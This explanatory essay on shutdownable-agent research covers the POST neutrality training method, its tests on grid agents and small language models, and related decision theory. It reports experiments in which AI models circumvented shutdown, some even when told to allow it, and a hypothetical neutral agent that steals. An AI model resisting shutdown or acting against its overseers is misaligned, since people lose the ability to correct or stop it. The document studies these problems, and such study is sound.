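The training method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent plays the same game many times without remembering earlier rounds. Suppose it can make each round long or short and has chosen long ten times in a row. With a typical setting, choosing long again would earn 0.59 times the normal reward, and choosing short would earn 1.69 times. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, it can vary its choices only by making them at random. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that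 the best policies under this reward choose each length equally often and do as well as possible for the length chosen.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tested the method on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. A later version of the paper reports tests of neural networks on grids not used in training. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so an agent can choose how long a run lasts. Agents trained only to collect coins always chose the same length on a given grid, while agents trained with the new reward varied their choice. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose (74%, compared with 64% to 67% for the others), perhaps because choosing randomly made them less likely to memorise the training grids.

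The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long trajectory. On new kinds of task, both trained models split their choices almost equally between short and long trajectories and nearly always chose the better result. The researchers then asked 500 questions in a different form from the training questions, like the one about the mayor's speech.

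| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Questions on which paying was the likelier answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Training on choices between definite lengths therefore affected choices between lotteries, as expected from Thornley's argument. But a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still accept a lower score to delay shutdown about a quarter of the time. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for every shutdown time, and Neutrality does not require that reluctance. These models were answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the results are weak evidence about how a capable agent would behave when facing a real one.

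### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad objects that an agent should often prefer to run longer, because it can then do more good. He gives a grid on which the agent has two moves, or five if it presses the button, and needs the extra moves to collect both coins. A POST agent presses the button only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. The researchers score the agent as fully useful because they compare it only with other agents that chose the same length.

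Defenders can answer that real choices are between lotteries, where the agent need not choose at random. But the neutral speechwriter still gives up half a point of expected score by leaving the schedule alone. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested how useful neutral agents are in the ordinary sense.

Thornley accepts that neutrality can also make an agent reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. Either way, it earns another $100 if it keeps running. Honesty earns $100 on average, compared with $3 for theft. But for any given shutdown time, theft earns $1 more, so the neutral agent steals. Developers could train the agent to dislike theft, since POST allows almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, but the proposal is meant to keep people safe if such training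 fails.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem justifies these drawbacks. In Thornley's theorem, nobody asks the agent to shut down. A request would be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes might obey simply because it was asked. He compares such an agent to his dog, which wants to eat what it finds but drops it when told to. One reply is that a misaligned agent may understand the request and not care. Thorstad accepts that such indifference would restore the argument, but says someone has to show that agents will have it.

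He also finds the experimental evidence weak. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models that continuing a series of mathematics problems would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models circumvented the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5 and o3 almost always complied, while Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

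### Will capable agents complete their preferences?

A more capable agent might fill in the gaps in its preferences that keep it neutral. But as explained earlier, an agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid being exploited without completing its preferences. Thornley concludes that money pumps give a POST agent no reason to change its preferences.

Further training is a more serious threat. The agents that learned only to collect coins had definite preferences about length, so a developer who later rewarded a POST agent for total output might accidentally remove its neutrality. The agent might also build new agents that are not neutral. Thornley replies that the agent's easiest way to get help is to copy itself, and that the copies would be neutral too. He also expects POST to be easier to train reliably than good values, because developers can see how long a trajectory lasted.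 The researchers plan to test this.

### People with incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues give another reason to drop completeness, this one about the people an AI serves. They study a robot that can act, do nothing, or let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.9 that the human would value its action at 10, and 0.1 that she would value it at −10. Acting has an expected value of 8. Deferring to a human who always decides correctly has an expected value of 9, because she would block the action if it were harmful. But if she decides wrongly 20% of the time, the expected value of deferring falls to 7, and the robot has a reason to act without her.

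There is a proof that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look as if she is making mistakes, because she may choose differently each time. Developers often force such choices when they train models on people's judgements. A robot that allowed for incomplete preferences could recognise when she can't compare the options, and would have less reason to distrust her.

One proposal for the shutdown problem is to give up continuity instead. The robot has a list of utility functions and uses each later one only to break ties in those before it. If obeying a shutdown instruction comes first, no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. But exact ties may be rare. If one plan has a 99.9999% chance of obedience and another has 99.9998%, the robot must choose the first even if it ruins the task. Designers could treat small differences as ties, but they would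 then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel use worst-case choice to handle a world too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each bit it guesses correctly. It relies on the hypothesis that every second bit is 0, which makes no prediction about the others. The agent therefore guesses 0 for every second bit and tosses a coin for the rest. If the hypothesis is true, the agent earns an average of at least 0.75 points per bit, as long as nothing in the environment can predict its coin tosses. This holds even if the other bits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff induction has no comparable guarantee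 if every program it considers is wrong about the other bits.

An infra-Bayesian agent gives weights to many partial hypotheses and maximises the weighted average of their worst cases. The typical guarantee is that if one of the hypotheses is true, the agent will in the long run do nearly as well as the best result any policy could ensure under that hypothesis. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published bounds on how fast such agents can learn. The guarantee depends on how much the hypothesis rules out, and is empty if the hypothesis allows anything to happen. It also generally requires that the agent can recover from any mistake, and environments with traps, where a mistake can be permanent, remain an open problem for the theory.

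The theory also covers some decision problems that involve predictors. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent considers two scenarios, one where the closed box is full and one where it is empty. Kosoy and Appel stipulate that a scenario counts as infinitely good if the agent's choice contradicts the prediction. The worst case for taking only the closed box is then $1,000,000 and the worst case for taking both is $1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box.

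### Updating sets of probabilities

The obvious way to update a set of probabilities is to conditionalise each member. In Ellsberg's urn, this leads an agent to abandon its plans. Suppose it has bet on "black or yellow", which has a worst-case value of $67, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. The probability of black is now between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1. The agent will pay to switch its bet to red, even though it preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" before learning this.

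New information can also make such an agent more uncertain, whatever that information turns out to be. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn that holds only black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. A bet that pays $100 on heads is worth $50. A witness then offers to say whether the results match, counting heads with black or tails with yellow as a match. Once the agent hears the answer, the probability of heads equals the unknown proportion of black balls if the results match, or of yellow balls if they don't. Either way, the worst-case value of the bet falls to $0, so the agent would pay up to $50 not to hear the answer.

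Kosoy and Appel avoid the change of plan with a different update rule. For each distribution, the agent remembers how probable the observation was and how much it would have gained if something else had happened. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it still counts what it would have won on yellow. Staying with black is then worth at least $67 and switching to red at least $33, so it keeps its bet. But its state of belief after an observation now depends on the value of events that did not happen, so this rule gives up the usual separation of beliefs from desires.

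### Pessimistic agents

In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter used worst-case choice to address the danger of permanent mistakes. Their agent selects models of the world in order of credence, highest first, until their total credence reaches a chosen threshold. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those models.

Suppose the agent faces the two levers from an earlier section and has four models.

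| Model | Credence | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.3 | All rewards end |
| D | 0.02 | All rewards end | 0.9 |

At a threshold of 85%, only A and B count, and the agent pulls the right-hand lever. At 95%, C counts too, and the agent pulls the left-hand lever. At 99%, each lever has a worst case of zero, so pessimism gives no guidance.

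Cohen and Hutter let the agent hand decisions to a mentor, such as a person, so that it doesn't stay with the left lever forever. If the mentor pulls the right lever and the rewards continue, the agent can rule out C. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even if its designers never listed the events they feared.

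These proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. They don't show that the agent will outperform its mentor, so if the mentor never risks pulling the right lever, the agent may get 0.3 forever. Like AIXI, the agent can't be run exactly on any computer.

### The missing probability in AIXI

AIXI itself makes a kind of worst-case choice. As in Solomonoff induction, its credences in the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Theorists often treat the missing probability as a chance of death, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proposes treating it as ignorance. Under this reading, if the credences in observing 0 and 1 are 0.5 and 0.3, the probability of observing 0 lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

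Wyeth and Hutter then evaluate a policy by its worst case over all the ways of assigning the missing probability. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst case is to receive no reward from then on, which is equivalent to death, and this gives AIXI's usual formula. They also show that if a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, a program can approximate these worst-case values from below. This need not be true of the values under the death interpretation.

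If rewards can't fall to zero, the interpretations can recommend different actions. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action has a 50% chance of giving 2 and a 50% chance of ending the interaction. The first reward counts for 1/2, the next for 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance and every reward must be 1 or 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3. An agent that plans for the worst case will therefore take the risk if the outcomes it considers don't include its own destruction.
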